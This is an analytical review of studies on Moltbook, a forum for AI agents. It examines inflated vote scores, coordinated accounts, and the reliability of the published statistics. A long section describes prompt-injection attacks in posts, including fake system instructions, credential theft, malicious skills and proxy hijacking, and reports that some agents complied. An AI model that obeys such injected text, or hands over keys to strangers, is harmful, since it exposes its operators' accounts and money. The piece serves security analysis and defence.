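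The four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1 to 0.5 per cent after 5 February, which Li attributes to action by Moltbook. Other accounts were already commenting in bulk, including ClaudeOpenBot, which wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours that day, typically two seconds apart. Another 174,282 comments in the data, more than the four accounts' total, have no author's name. Li suspects that the platform posted them automatically or that someone tried to hide who wrote them, but a fault in collecting the data could also explain the missing names.

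### Groups of linked accounts

Zhang and colleagues flagged 3,734 accounts (13.7 per cent) as possibly sharing an operator with other accounts. They used four signs: identical posts, activity at the same times, names that differed only by a number, and accounts replying to their own posts. They conclude that these accounts belonged to coordinated campaigns.

The 141 numbered accounts in the coalition_node_ family are strong evidence of a shared operator, since unrelated operators are very unlikely to have chosen those names. Other signs have innocent explanations. 1,183 accounts commented under their own posts, but an agent that does this may just be continuing the discussion. Two accounts, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, were both active in 61 of the 64 ten-minute periods in which either was active. They may have had the same operator, but two agents with heartbeats set to the same minute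 would also overlap almost perfectly. Only 20 accounts showed three or more of the signs, so the one-in-seven figure is better read as an upper estimate from these signs than as a count of puppets.

### How scores became inflated

Moltbook's scores were even less reliable than its comments. An agent named CircuitDreamer explained why in a post titled "The Scoreboard is Fake", which drew 9,941 comments. The fault was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous requests. A site should check whether an account has already voted before counting its vote. If many votes from one account arrive together, each can pass the check before the site records any of the others, and all of them count. The post included working code that readers could use to cheat.

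The highest scores on the site make little sense without cheating of some kind. Zhang and colleagues list the top four posts:

| Post | Account | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEAR WAR | Cybercassi | 730,718 | 1,023 |
| Awakening to Autonomy | SlimeZone | 730,708 | 1,533 |
| Awakening Code: Breaking Free | EnronEnjoyer | 719,000 | 3,457 |
| Path to Autonomy (title in Chinese) | MilkMan | 585,886 | 563 |

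The archive contains only 27,269 agents, so the top two posts would each have needed about 27 votes from every agent. Three of the four posts came from the accounts that flooded the site with comments. The top two scores differ by ten points, which suggests that the same script may have voted for both and that Cybercassi may have been connected to the other accounts.

The inflated votes were apparently gone by the time Li collected data in February. Li's average scores imply a total of about 1.9 million points for all 226,938 posts, less than the 2.77 million that these four posts alone had in the earlier archive. Moltbook may have removed the inflated votes, or Li may have excluded extreme values.

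### Whether attack posts scored six times higher

Zhang and colleagues report that posts containing attacks had a mean score of 309.3 and normal posts 51.3, and conclude that Moltbook's ranking system "actively amplifies adversarial content". Their main examples are the four posts with inflated scores, which they class as social engineering (attempts to manipulate the reader). The gap in comments was much smaller, at 8.0 per attack post and 3.8 per normal one.

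Four scores this extreme could easily distort the average. The study's attack detector flagged 15,915 items. If the mean score of 309.3 covered all of them, they had about 4.92 million points in total, more than half of which came from the top four posts. Without those four, the mean would fall to about 135, or 2.6 times the normal score.

But both means must describe posts only, so the mean given for the 15,915 items cannot have covered all of them. The detector also searched comments, which scored 0.15 points or less on average, and including hundreds of thousands of them would have pulled the normal mean far below 51.3.

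Judging by the paper's other figures, roughly 5,600 of the 137,485 posts were attack posts. The paper gives separate mean scores for posts with and without crypto keywords (34.3 and 96.3), which combine to a mean of 61.9 for all posts. Its figures for posts with and without safety themes give almost the same result. Attack posts averaged 309.3 and normal posts 51.3, so about 4.1 per cent of posts must be attack posts for the overall mean to be 61.9.

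Those 5,600 posts would have had about 1.74 million points in total. The top four posts had 2.77 million, so they cannot all be among the attack posts that Zhang and colleagues averaged. At most two can be, and Zhang and colleagues must have counted the others as normal. This may not hold if the averages came from an earlier snapshot of the scores than the list of top posts, which is possible because the archive saved the site daily.

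Setting the four posts aside gives very different answers depending on how the detector had classified them:

| Top posts counted as attacks | Mean of remaining attack posts | Mean of remaining normal posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 309 | 30 | about 10 |
| One | 180 to 205 | 35 to 36 | 5 to 6 |
| Two | 50 to 78 | 40 to 41 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

The sixfold figure is therefore not reliable evidence that agents preferred attacks. Attack posts might have been ten times as popular as normal ones or hardly more popular at all, and other inflated scores could change the result again. Medians would have been a better measure because a few huge scores barely affect them. Even a reliable gap would not show that agents liked the attack posts, because their writers could have inflated the votes.

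Zhang and colleagues found that crypto posts scored 64 per cent lower than other posts, and they take this as a sign that voting offered some resistance to spam. Removing the same four posts cuts the difference to about 33 per cent, if none of them counted as a crypto post.

### What this means for agents that rely on scores

While the false votes stood, an agent that requested Moltbook's all-time top posts would have received the four inflated posts first. Zhang and colleagues describe EnronEnjoyer's post as encouraging agents to break their safety guidelines. Its author did not need to persuade any agents to vote for it, because a script could cast the votes.

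Sorting posts by date avoids the effect of false votes, but an account can still fill the feed by posting in bulk. After Hackerclaw's 4,999 posts on 31 January, an agent reading the newest posts 25 at a time, as in the skill file's example, would have needed about 200 requests to get past them. Comment counts are also a poor guide to quality, since four accounts could add more than 100,000 comments in a day.

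Moltbook could fix the race condition so that each account had only one vote, but an operator with 141 numbered accounts would still have 141 votes. Counting one vote per verified owner would help more, although people can create extra X accounts to act as owners. An agent would be safer treating a score, like the text of the post, as a claim by strangers and never as a reason to trust an instruction. It could also read only the accounts it already follows, if it chose them carefully. The second campaign of 31 January tried to exploit that choice by telling agents to follow the accounts behind it.

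## Malicious instructions in posts and how agents responded

The fake system instructions that Hackerclaw and thehackerman posted on 31 January asked agents only for votes and follows. Other posts on Moltbook asked agents to share API keys, transfer crypto or install unknown software, any of which could harm their operators. Published estimates of how common such posts were range from about 1 to 18 per cent, mainly because the studies count different things.

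### From reading a post to acting on it

A post can do this kind of harm only if an agent reads it, treats part of it as an instruction, has the access to carry it out, and does so. *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, from Zenity Labs, a company that secures AI agents, describes an attack on crypto wallets that depended on all four conditions. An account complained that its operator abused it and claimed to be publishing his wallet key in revenge. Interested agents could find the account's other posts, which contained instructions for building a skill that would transfer crypto without asking for confirmation.

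Most agents would never have seen a given post. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, crypto spam filled the main submolt so quickly that new posts soon dropped off the list of the 15 newest. The company gives two estimates of how long a post stayed on that list, less than a minute and five to ten minutes. An agent that checked the list every 30 minutes would have had about a 3 per cent chance of seeing a post that lasted one minute, and a 17 to 33 per cent chance if it lasted five to ten. The spam therefore accidentally gave agents some protection from malicious posts. But some posts stayed near the top of the "hot" list for more than 17 days, so an attack that got there, perhaps through fake votes, would have reached far more agents.

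Moltbook also suspended accounts that repeated a post, for a day the first time and then for a week. Zenity Labs got around this by using several accounts and varying the wording. An operator can prevent an agent with valuable access from reading malicious posts by keeping it off the site.

At the second step, the model has to treat a stranger's text as an instruction. OpenClaw has no layer that separates the two, as Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* points out, so the main defence is the model's training. Good models often recognize crude attacks. Zenity Labs tested agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus on a copy of the feed with one post replaced. The agents largely ignored simple injections and skipped or downvoted posts that pushed too hard for engagement. They responded better to stories that ended with an open question, and to posts about heartbeats and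 skills. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester could not get an agent to publish a fake system broadcast on a simulated Moltbook, even by encoding the text and claiming to run an authorized security exercise. Weaker models may be easier to fool, and Zenity could not find out which models other people's agents used.

Agents' responses also depend on where an instruction appears. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examined how activity on Moltbook responded to six changes in the platform's instruction files. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the heartbeat checklist. If agents ignore advice in posts too, attackers have a strong reason to get their text into a skill or configuration file instead.

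An agent that obeys a malicious instruction can use only the access it has, but many OpenClaw agents can do nearly everything their operator can. Fortune (2026) quoted the security researcher Nathan Hamiel as saying, "These systems are operating as 'you'." Jamieson O'Reilly, who found Moltbook's open database, advised operators in 404 Media to give an agent only the access its task requires. The wallet attack included an attempt to create a missing tool, so operators should also treat the ability to write or install skills as a form of access. If an agent needs to make payments, a separate program should ask the operator to approve them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) explains that text that subverts an agent can also subvert a safeguard running inside it.

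At the last step, the agent acts on its operator's computer or accounts. An isolated environment limits which files it can reach, and blocking connections to unknown servers can stop it from sending data out. Neither measure protects an email account that the agent is allowed to use. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that Platformer quotes, warns that an attacker can delay the harm by splitting an instruction into harmless-looking pieces, which the agent saves to memory and later combines. An operator who checked the agent's actions right after its visit would see nothing wrong.

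### Five types of attack

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs describes five types of attack that its reviewers noticed among the posts it classed as malicious:

- Engagement hijacking makes agents vote, follow or repost. The fake system instructions of 31 January are an example.
- Skill injection adds to or changes what an agent can do. One post recruited testers for a "master skill", which agents would download from an outside server and save among their own skills.
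- Credential theft aims at API keys and passwords. One account remarked that its human shared API keys all the time, and then asked other agents for theirs.
- Proxy installation routes an agent's traffic through a stranger's server. One post offered all agents free use of Claude Opus 4.5. The server's owner could have read every prompt from an agent that accepted, and altered the replies.
- Host execution runs code on the operator's computer. One post invited agents to help build a "hospital", and joining meant downloading and running a script without knowing what it did.

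The types overlap. 10a Labs classifies a post demanding three urgent upvotes as credential theft because it told agents to use their Moltbook keys, although its apparent aim was to get votes. 10a Labs also lists a guide to becoming a citizen of "MoltGov" under two types because the guide's software stole API keys and added the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

Several of these invitations looked much like legitimate ones. Agents joined Moltbook by fetching a file from the web and following it, and some joined the Church of Molt by running a script. An agent with a strict rule against following instructions from websites could not have joined in the usual way. An invitation's safety depends on who wrote the file and what the file does, and both are hard to judge from the invitation. 10a Labs found malicious posts in ordinary discussions of trading and agent tools, so avoiding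 disreputable submolts would not have helped much.

### Malicious skills

An invitation to install software is more convincing if the software is already on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry. The AI security company Straiker traced an operation that distributed a skill through the registry and promoted it on Moltbook. According to SecurityWeek, the operator went by 26medias on ClawHub and BobVonNeumann on Moltbook and X. The skill, bob-p2p, posed as a marketplace for online services. It instructed agents to store the private keys of their crypto wallets in plain text and to buy worthless BOB tokens. In all, Straiker found 71 overtly malicious skills and another 73 that behaved in high-risk ways.

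Skills are more dangerous than posts because an agent loads them as part of its own instructions. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found no separation between a skill's instructions and the agent's authority. Installing a malicious skill therefore gives its author complete control over the agent's identity, including any accounts where the agent is logged in. Popular skills aren't necessarily safe, since one of the fake trading skills covered by Fortune had reached ClawHub's front page.

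Moltbook also helped spread warnings. The AI Times' *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (2026) reports that a security researcher named Rufio scanned 286 skills in January and found one, disguised as a weather tool, that read the file where most agents kept their API keys and sent the contents to an outside website. eudaemon_0 wrote about the finding on Moltbook, warning that "most agents install skills without reading the source", and the thread quickly became the most discussed of the week.

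### How common the attacks were

The main estimates come from three studies of the site's first days and weeks. For Zhang and colleagues' study, the item counts for separate categories and all shares of posts and comments are calculated from the totals and percentages in the paper.

| Study | What it counted | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Talk* | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 41,793 | 18.28% of posts |
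| *When Agents Talk* | Malicious posts only | 3,378 | 1.48% of posts |
| Simula's *Risk Assessment Report* | Posts with instructions aimed at AI readers | 506 | 2.6% of posts |
| Zhang and colleagues | All detected attacks | 15,915 | 3.3% of posts and comments |
| Zhang and colleagues | API injection | about 9,790 | 2.0% of posts and comments |
| Zhang and colleagues | Social engineering | about 5,080 | 1.1% of posts and comments |
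| Zhang and colleagues | Prompt injection | about 590 | 0.1% of posts and comments |

The 18.28 per cent figure is a poor measure of attacks, because about 70 per cent of those posts were in the broad manipulative category and another 20 per cent were insults or harassment. Such posts can be rude or overwrought without containing instructions for agents.

The 1.48 per cent figure probably understates the share of posts containing prompt injection. The second campaign of 31 January consisted of 1,884 posts with fake system instructions, but the largest group of similar posts in 10a Labs' malicious category has only about 207. The firm's model must have put most of the campaign in another category, probably the manipulative one. Adding the whole campaign would raise the malicious share to about 2.3 per cent.

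Simula's *Risk Assessment Report* looked specifically for embedded instructions. Its archive held less than half of the posts then on the site, and only 60 by thehackerman, so it also missed most of the campaign. Its figure of 2.6 per cent might have been noticeably higher with a complete archive.

Of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues detected, 61.5 per cent were API injection, 31.9 per cent social engineering and 3.7 per cent prompt injection. The last two figures, which are often quoted, are not shares of all posts. The paper does not define API injection, but Simula uses a similar term for commands that someone puts in a post or comment in the hope that agents will run them. If Zhang and colleagues mean the same thing, API injection is a kind of prompt injection, and the two categories together cover about 2.1 per cent of posts and comments.

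The estimates then agree fairly well, at roughly 2 per cent. Attacks came in bursts, but if they had been spread evenly, an agent reading 25 posts at a time would have met at least one on about two in five visits. Automatic searches also make mistakes. They may count a tutorial that quotes a sample command from Moltbook's skill file as an attack and miss a persuasive story with a harmful link.

None of these figures shows how often the attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues write that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but the percentages they cite show only how often each appeared. In Simula's report, an account named AdolfHitler wrote 17 of the 28 comments containing API commands and produced 18 of the 21 matches for manipulative language. It told readers that any hesitation they felt was "trained compliance". The report's abstract makes a stronger claim than Zhang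 and colleagues do, on less evidence. It concludes that such techniques are "both effective and scalable", although the researchers did not test whether any agent obeyed. Michael Riegler, who co-wrote the report, later said in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the worst accounts were following instructions and had not come up with this behavior on their own.

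### How agents replied

Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5 per cent of responses to attacks as defensive, meaning warnings or reports, and 4.9 per cent as compliant. In another 17.0 per cent, agents discussed the attack philosophically. The remaining 70.6 per cent were presumably neutral, so philosophical discussion was the most common response only among replies that took some position.

The percentages are shares of replies, many of which came from a few accounts. One account, botcrong, posted the same contemplative text 10,637 times, about 3 per cent of all comments in the data. If the study's method counted that text as philosophy, those comments could make up a few of the 17 percentage points.

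Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training that makes agents thoughtful also makes them vulnerable to attacks with a philosophical framing. But agents may reply philosophically just because the post is philosophical. One of the paper's main examples of social engineering is EnronEnjoyer's post about breaking free from human chains, which an agent could discuss at length without changing its behavior. The conclusion would need evidence that agents that replied this way were more likely to do what the attacker wanted.

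A compliant reply does not prove that an agent complied, because a language model can write that it has upvoted a post or installed a skill without having used any tool. An agent can also obey without commenting, and if it sends a key to an outside server, nothing appears on Moltbook. The 4.9 per cent figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how often agents obeyed.

One post in the data directly tested whether agents would follow a hidden instruction. Its author hid a request in the text for agents to reply with a code word and their username. Any agent that gave the code word had probably followed the instruction, since the reply was itself the requested action. Zhang and colleagues describe the post but do not say how many agents answered it.

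### Whether warnings amount to a norm

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, asked whether agents discourage each other from risky behavior. They used 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from an archive covering 14,490 agents. To find posts that might prompt an action, they counted cues such as "run", "must" and "how to" in each post and divided the count by the post's length. They classed any post scoring above zero as action-inducing, so a single cue was enough, and 7,173 posts (18.4 per cent) qualified. The similarity to 10a Labs' 18.28 per cent is a coincidence, because Manik and Wang's measure also includes harmless instructions, such as recipes.

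Manik and Wang also sorted comments by keywords. Phrases such as "good idea" marked an endorsement, and phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" marked what they call norm enforcement. The other two categories were insults and everything else, and most comments fell into the last. Endorsements outnumbered warnings overall. Warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than to other posts, while endorsements made up a slightly smaller share. They call the difference significant, but they show the shares only in charts and describe no statistical test. At least 85 per cent of the posts in their data had no comments, so most risky instructions went unchallenged.

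Manik and Wang see the warnings as an early form of social regulation, but training is a simpler explanation. Developers teach models to caution people about risky commands, and a model would probably write the same warning if it were the only agent on the site. The keywords can also misclassify replies, because posts about security often contain instructions. If one agent advises others to check skills before installing them, and another replies that unchecked skills are unsafe, the reply would count as a rebuke even though it agrees with the post.

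Researchers could test whether training explains the warnings by showing the same posts to the same models outside Moltbook. If the models gave just as many warnings there, a norm would not be needed to explain them. The evidence for a norm would be stronger if agents warned more often the longer they had been on the site, if submolts enforced different rules, or if authors withdrew instructions after criticism. Authors probably seldom did so, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent never returned to their own threads.

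Zenity Labs saw agents analyze the wallet attack in detail and caution others against processing it. Other agents worked out that a post's claim to be popular was meant to attract votes. Such warnings can be useful whatever produced them, but an agent may act on a post in its feed without fetching the comments, and an attacker can add reassuring comments from other accounts. Zenity also mentions a more promising idea, a threat feed in which agents report suspicious content and people review the findings.

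### Leaked keys and passwords

Agents can also put their operators at risk by publishing secrets, even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that matched the patterns of API keys, from 101 agents. Brach and colleagues found only 48 in a dataset with about five times as many posts and comments, but they counted only keys in a format that OpenAI uses, "sk-" followed by at least 20 characters. Zhang and colleagues presumably used much broader patterns. Brach and colleagues also found 140 password-like strings and seven possible seed phrases, which are lists of words that restore a crypto wallet.

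Neither study tested whether the keys worked. A match could be an expired key, a placeholder in a tutorial, a string a model made up, or bait like the wallet key in the revenge story. Brach and colleagues searched for passwords by matching whatever followed the word "password" and a separator, so "password: required" could match. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found keyword matching insufficient because harmless instructions often mention API keys. Searches also miss secrets without a standard format, such as a password in the middle of an anecdote.

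*Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for connecting AI models to tools. Only 2,117, about 9 per cent, were valid. At that rate, about 50 of the 572 keys on Moltbook would work, though the true share could be quite different. Even a valid key may never have reached an attacker, a point that *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) makes about secret-scanning in general. An agent cannot post a key that its model never receives, so following the principle in that paper's title would prevent this kind of leak.

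Zhang and colleagues also report 25,376 potential security issues, but this total is a poor measure of leaks. It includes 6,128 references to system prompts, including mentions of SOUL.md, which agents discussed constantly. One account, EmpusaAI, produced nearly a third of the total. The researchers suspect that a few operators ran automated tools to extract secrets, although an agent posting its own technical logs might produce similar matches.

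Zerhoudi and colleagues found API keys and login tokens in a larger collection of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. They also found 12,470 Ethereum addresses, which are less worrying because people share wallet addresses to receive money. Some private messages in Moltbook's exposed database also contained OpenAI keys in plain text.

### Exposure and compromise

These studies mostly measure what agents could have read. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure whether agents were compromised, and Manik and Wang had no information on whether agents carried out any instructions. Zenity Labs did not verify whether the wallet attack succeeded. No public report appears to have traced a theft or an infected computer to an agent that obeyed a Moltbook post. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites Simula's 506 posts as a sign that the risk "isn't hypothetical",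 but the posts show only that attacks were attempted, and damage from them is still hypothetical.

Zenity Labs' field experiment is the closest thing to a demonstration. Its researchers published posts about building an "agent mesh", each linking to a harmless page that recorded visitors. They used several accounts and added some of the upvotes themselves, including 14 of the 35 on one post. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries.

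This is good evidence that a post can lead agents to contact a stranger's server, but the number of agents is uncertain. An agent can use several IP addresses or share one with other agents, and people and search-engine crawlers can also follow links on a public forum. Zenity Labs refers to over 1,000 agents in its results but to hundreds in its conclusion. Following a link is also a normal part of reading a forum, and an agent that opened the page might still have refused to run a script or hand over a key. But a real attacker could have used the page to try a second, more harmful instruction.

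The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody suffered harm. An operator may not notice a stolen key for weeks, and may never connect it with a forum post. Proof would normally require a log showing that the agent read the post and then carried out its instruction. Researchers have such logs from laboratory tests of self-spreading prompts, but Moltbook agents' logs are on their operators' computers. Crypto theft is a partial exception because blockchains are public. Researchers could look for payments to the wallet addresses in malicious posts, although they would still have to show that an agent had sent the money.

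## Whether the agents formed a society

Tens of thousands of accounts can post on one forum and barely interact. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, warns that a forum can look social when many agents react to the same popular post while ignoring one another, or when large numbers of posts go unanswered. Better evidence of a society would be agents that respond to those who contact them, keep a conversation going, change their behavior because of other agents, or hold each other to shared standards. On most of these measures, Moltbook's agents look less social than people on similar forums, although some widely quoted figures exaggerate the gap.

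### Returned contact

Reciprocity is the share of links between accounts that are returned. Li drew a link from one agent to another if the first had commented on any of the second's posts. In the data, 371 pairs of agents had commented on each other's posts, so 742 of the 68,207 links, or 1.09 per cent, were returned. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis that used the same definition, found 1.0 per cent.

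Li's definition leaves out the most ordinary kind of conversation, in which an agent comments on a post and the post's author answers there. Li counts a returned link only if the author also comments on one of the agent's own posts. Holtz and Zhang et al. link each comment to the author of whatever it answers, so the author's answer counts. Both studies found higher reciprocity than Li.

| Study | Period (2026) | What counts as a link | Reciprocity |
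|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | to 31 January | Answering an agent's post or comment | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | to 5 February | Answering an agent's post or comment | 4.1% |
| *Let There Be Claws* | to 8 February | Commenting on an agent's post | 1.0% |
| Li | to 10 February | Commenting on an agent's post | 1.09% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | to 9 March | Interaction between agents | 3.3% |

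Zhang and colleagues may also have counted in a different unit, since they give the share of "unique interaction pairs" that are reciprocal. If two agents that answered each other count as one pair rather than two links, 4.1 per cent of pairs is equivalent to 7.9 per cent of links.

Missing comments lower these figures further. A random half of the site's links would include both directions of a returned link only a quarter of the time, which would halve the measured reciprocity. Li had only a fraction of the comments. Zhang and colleagues' archive has 345,580 comments from nine days, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues found 2.2 million on a single day between 4 and 6 February. But Zerhoudi and colleagues' collection is much more complete, with 6.7 million comments, and still gives a reciprocity of only 3.3 per cent, so missing data are probably not the main reason for the low figures.

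Holtz's much higher figure comes from a time when only 6,159 agents were active and were more likely to meet again. The figure doesn't necessarily mean they were getting to know each other. The median agent had replied to only one other agent, while a few accounts replied to a great many. An account that comments on everyone's posts will return every link it receives, even if it ignores who sent it.

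Li describes reciprocity on Moltbook as 23 times lower than in human networks, where 20 to 30 per cent is typical. The human figures depend on how a link is defined. Zerhoudi and colleagues give a range of 22 to 60 per cent for human platforms, but the 22 per cent measures mutual follows on Twitter, and following someone back takes less effort than replying to them. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain unless researchers apply one definition to both kinds of site.

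### Wide, shallow threads

Most comments on Moltbook reply to the post rather than to another comment (88.8 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' data and 93.8 per cent in Li's). Holtz found that 94.6 per cent of posts in the first days received at least one comment, but 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives 93.5 per cent as the share of *posts* without replies, apparently by mistake.

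Sources disagree about how deep the threads went. Zhang and colleagues count a direct reply to a post as depth 0 and found nothing beyond depth 4, which they describe as a structural ceiling. Holtz's maximum of 5 is the same depth, because Holtz counts a direct reply as 1. But De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, whose data cover eight months, found some deeper threads. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the deepest comment was typically at depth 2 and rarely beyond 6, on Zhang and colleagues' scale. The apparent ceiling probably resulted from data that covered a short period and came from an incomplete archive. Moltbook's API made nested comments hard to collect, and missing a single long exchange can lower the maximum.

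Zerhoudi and colleagues describe 85.6 per cent of conversations as flat, meaning that no reply received a reply, while De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13.2 per cent of discussions were flat. The two figures are compatible because the lower one covers only discussions with at least 25 comments. A post with two comments is likely to be flat on any forum, and Moltbook had a great many small threads.

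As discussions grew, they widened much more than they deepened. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia estimate that depth grew with the number of comments raised to the power 0.1, and width with the power 1.1. Width is the largest number of comments at any one depth. A discussion with ten times as many comments would be about a quarter deeper and more than ten times wider. Human threads on Reddit often go beyond depth 10.

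Few post authors returned to their own threads. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, fewer than 9 per cent ever did, compared with 30 to 40 per cent on Reddit. Some of those who never returned had posted once and left the site for good, so they were not active agents ignoring their replies.

Li also reports that threads have an "intrinsic forgetting mechanism", with the influence of a human-prompted post fading faster than that of an autonomous one. The evidence is mainly word counts. In threads that Li attributes to human prompting, the average length fell from 119 words for posts to 65 for direct replies and 16 for replies at depth 2. In autonomous threads, the corresponding averages were 67, 68 and 38. But replies are normally shorter than the posts they answer, and an agent can agree with an entire post in 16 words. The comparison also depends on Li's timing labels, which do not reliably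 identify human prompting.

### Regularities shared with human forums

Moltbook resembles human forums more closely in its overall statistics. After leaving out posts that spam accounts had flooded, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that a small number of posts and submolts attracted most of the activity, as on human sites.

Such distributions often approximately follow a power law, in which the number of posts above a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size increases tenfold. For comments per post on Moltbook, the fitted exponent is 2.22, so posts with at least 1,000 comments are about one-seventeenth as common as posts with at least 100. On Reddit, exponents of 1.7 to 1.9 put this ratio between one-fifth and one-eighth, so very large discussions are less rare there. The pure power law fitted well during Moltbook's launch, but over eight months a lognormal curve, which has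 fewer extreme values, fits better.

Attention on Moltbook also fades much as it does on Twitter. A Twitter conversation's proportional growth rate is roughly inversely proportional to its age, so after ten hours it is about a tenth of what it was after one. On Moltbook, the rate falls somewhat more steeply, to about one-seventeenth over the same period. The decline looks much the same for posts from each month between February and August, which suggests that the launch did not cause it.

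The clearest difference is in voting. A post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook (upvotes grow with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79). De Marzo, Marin and Garcia ruled out four explanations, including downvotes, which made up only 0.31 per cent of votes, and the poster's standing, but left the cause open. Another possibility is that agents comment repeatedly under the same post more often than people do. This would add comments without adding upvotes, since an account should have only one vote per post.

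These regularities can arise without any social life. Holtz found that agents in the main network were an average of 2.91 steps apart, but notes that short paths and power laws also occur in networks that are not social. Moltbook's feed could produce the other patterns. Sorting by "hot" shows popular posts to more agents, whose comments may keep those posts popular, and sorting by "new" pushes each post down as others arrive. Scripts that left the same comment on whatever they found in the feed could therefore generate both a few huge discussions and fading attention.

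*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) shows that copying alone can produce such patterns. In June 2026, thousands of agents taking a timed test found they could edit a small public wiki and used it to help each other pass. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Simple models in which agents copy whatever they can see reproduced the uneven number of agents per page and the parts from which agents built their names. The agents really were cooperating, so copying does not rule out cooperation, but the statistics alone could not have shown that they were.

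### Whether agents changed each other

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a separate study from Ning Li's, tested directly for influence. It defines socialization as a change in an agent's behavior that results from sustained interaction with other agents, beyond changes that would have happened anyway. To measure this, Li, Li and Zhou converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar numbers.

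For each agent with at least ten posts, the researchers first compared the earlier half with the later half. The subjects most agents wrote about changed only modestly, and the most active agents changed least. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average content as towards it. That average settled within days, while individual posts stayed varied.

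In another test, Li, Li and Zhou examined whether agents learned from votes. They divided an agent's posts into groups of about ten and picked out the highest- and lowest-scoring 30 per cent of each group. They then checked whether the agent's next group was closer in meaning to the high scorers and further from the low scorers. As a control, they repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled among the posts. The real scores predicted the agent's later posts no better than the shuffled ones.

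The third test was whether commenting on a post influences an agent. If it does, the agent's later posts should resemble that post more than its earlier ones did. The researchers compared about 20 of the agent's posts before each comment with about 20 afterwards, and did the same for random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. The results were nearly the same for both.

These tests are well designed and provide good evidence against strong, general influence. They could still miss narrower effects. The vote test covers only an agent's own scores, but an agent can also learn from what succeeds for others. In the ChatBotKit log, for example, an agent chose its subject because similar posts were doing well. The comment test measures change across 20 posts, so it could easily miss a single borrowed idea, such as the isnād.

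The choice of agents could also have affected the results. An agent needed at least 40 posts in about three weeks to have 20 on either side of a comment. Many accounts that posted this often may have been scripts repeating fixed text to claim crypto tokens, and such scripts cannot adapt. If Li, Li and Zhou included these accounts, their results would understate how far the other agents could change.

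*MoltNet* (2026), another early study of social behavior on the site, may suggest the opposite. Brach and colleagues cite research by Feng and others as finding that agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behavior typical of their training data, and they also report a shift towards the kinds of content that attracted upvotes. That shift could have occurred without individual agents learning from votes, if agents that already wrote popular kinds of posts became more active or other agents left.

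Li, Li and Zhou also looked for lasting leaders. For each day, they ranked agents by the attention they received, giving more weight to attention from prominent agents. Only a handful stood out on any day, and these changed from day to day. When the researchers posted questions asking which accounts or posts were influential, the agents' answers showed no consensus and included made-up references.

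Lu and colleagues, by contrast, report that a few hubs dominated the site throughout. They count every thread in which an agent took part, so an account that comments everywhere is a hub even if nobody answers it. Li, Li and Zhou's ranking places agents higher when they receive comments. The same accounts could therefore have commented heavily throughout while no account stayed at the top of that ranking.

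Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook's own instructions influenced the agents. They traced changes to these instructions through 41 archived copies of the site's files. New rate limits and content filters had immediate effects, and daily posts halved after Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat checklist in early March. Agents responded much more clearly to these changes than they did to each other in Li, Li and Zhou's tests.

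Comparing behavior before and after a change can't always separate its effect from that of other events at the time. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the peak in comments between 4 and 6 February to an instruction change, but several mass-commenting accounts were also active on 5 February. The finding that agents ignored advice until it became a step in the checklist is more convincing, because the advice stayed much the same when it was moved there.

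### Gossip and disagreement

People often maintain a group's standards by gossiping about members who break them. Hua and colleagues looked for gossip on Moltbook, defining it as praise, criticism or another judgment of someone outside the conversation. They compared their random sample of Moltbook posts with one of the same size from PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board. They chose PTT over Reddit because Moltbook copies Reddit's design, and agents might imitate its style too.

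Gossip was rarer on Moltbook than on PTT. Gossip about anyone other than human celebrities appeared in 2.3 per cent of Moltbook posts and 13.8 per cent of PTT posts, a sixfold difference. Without the minting posts, the Moltbook figure rises to 5.3 per cent and the difference falls to 2.6-fold. About 65 per cent of the agents' gossip was about other agents, and 22 per cent was about their own operators.

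On both sites, the first reply usually agreed with the judgment, but Hua and colleagues found that somebody eventually challenged it in 65.1 per cent of human threads and only 21.3 per cent of agent threads. When the first relevant reply agreed, 83.6 per cent of agent threads never included a challenge, compared with 44.7 per cent of human ones.

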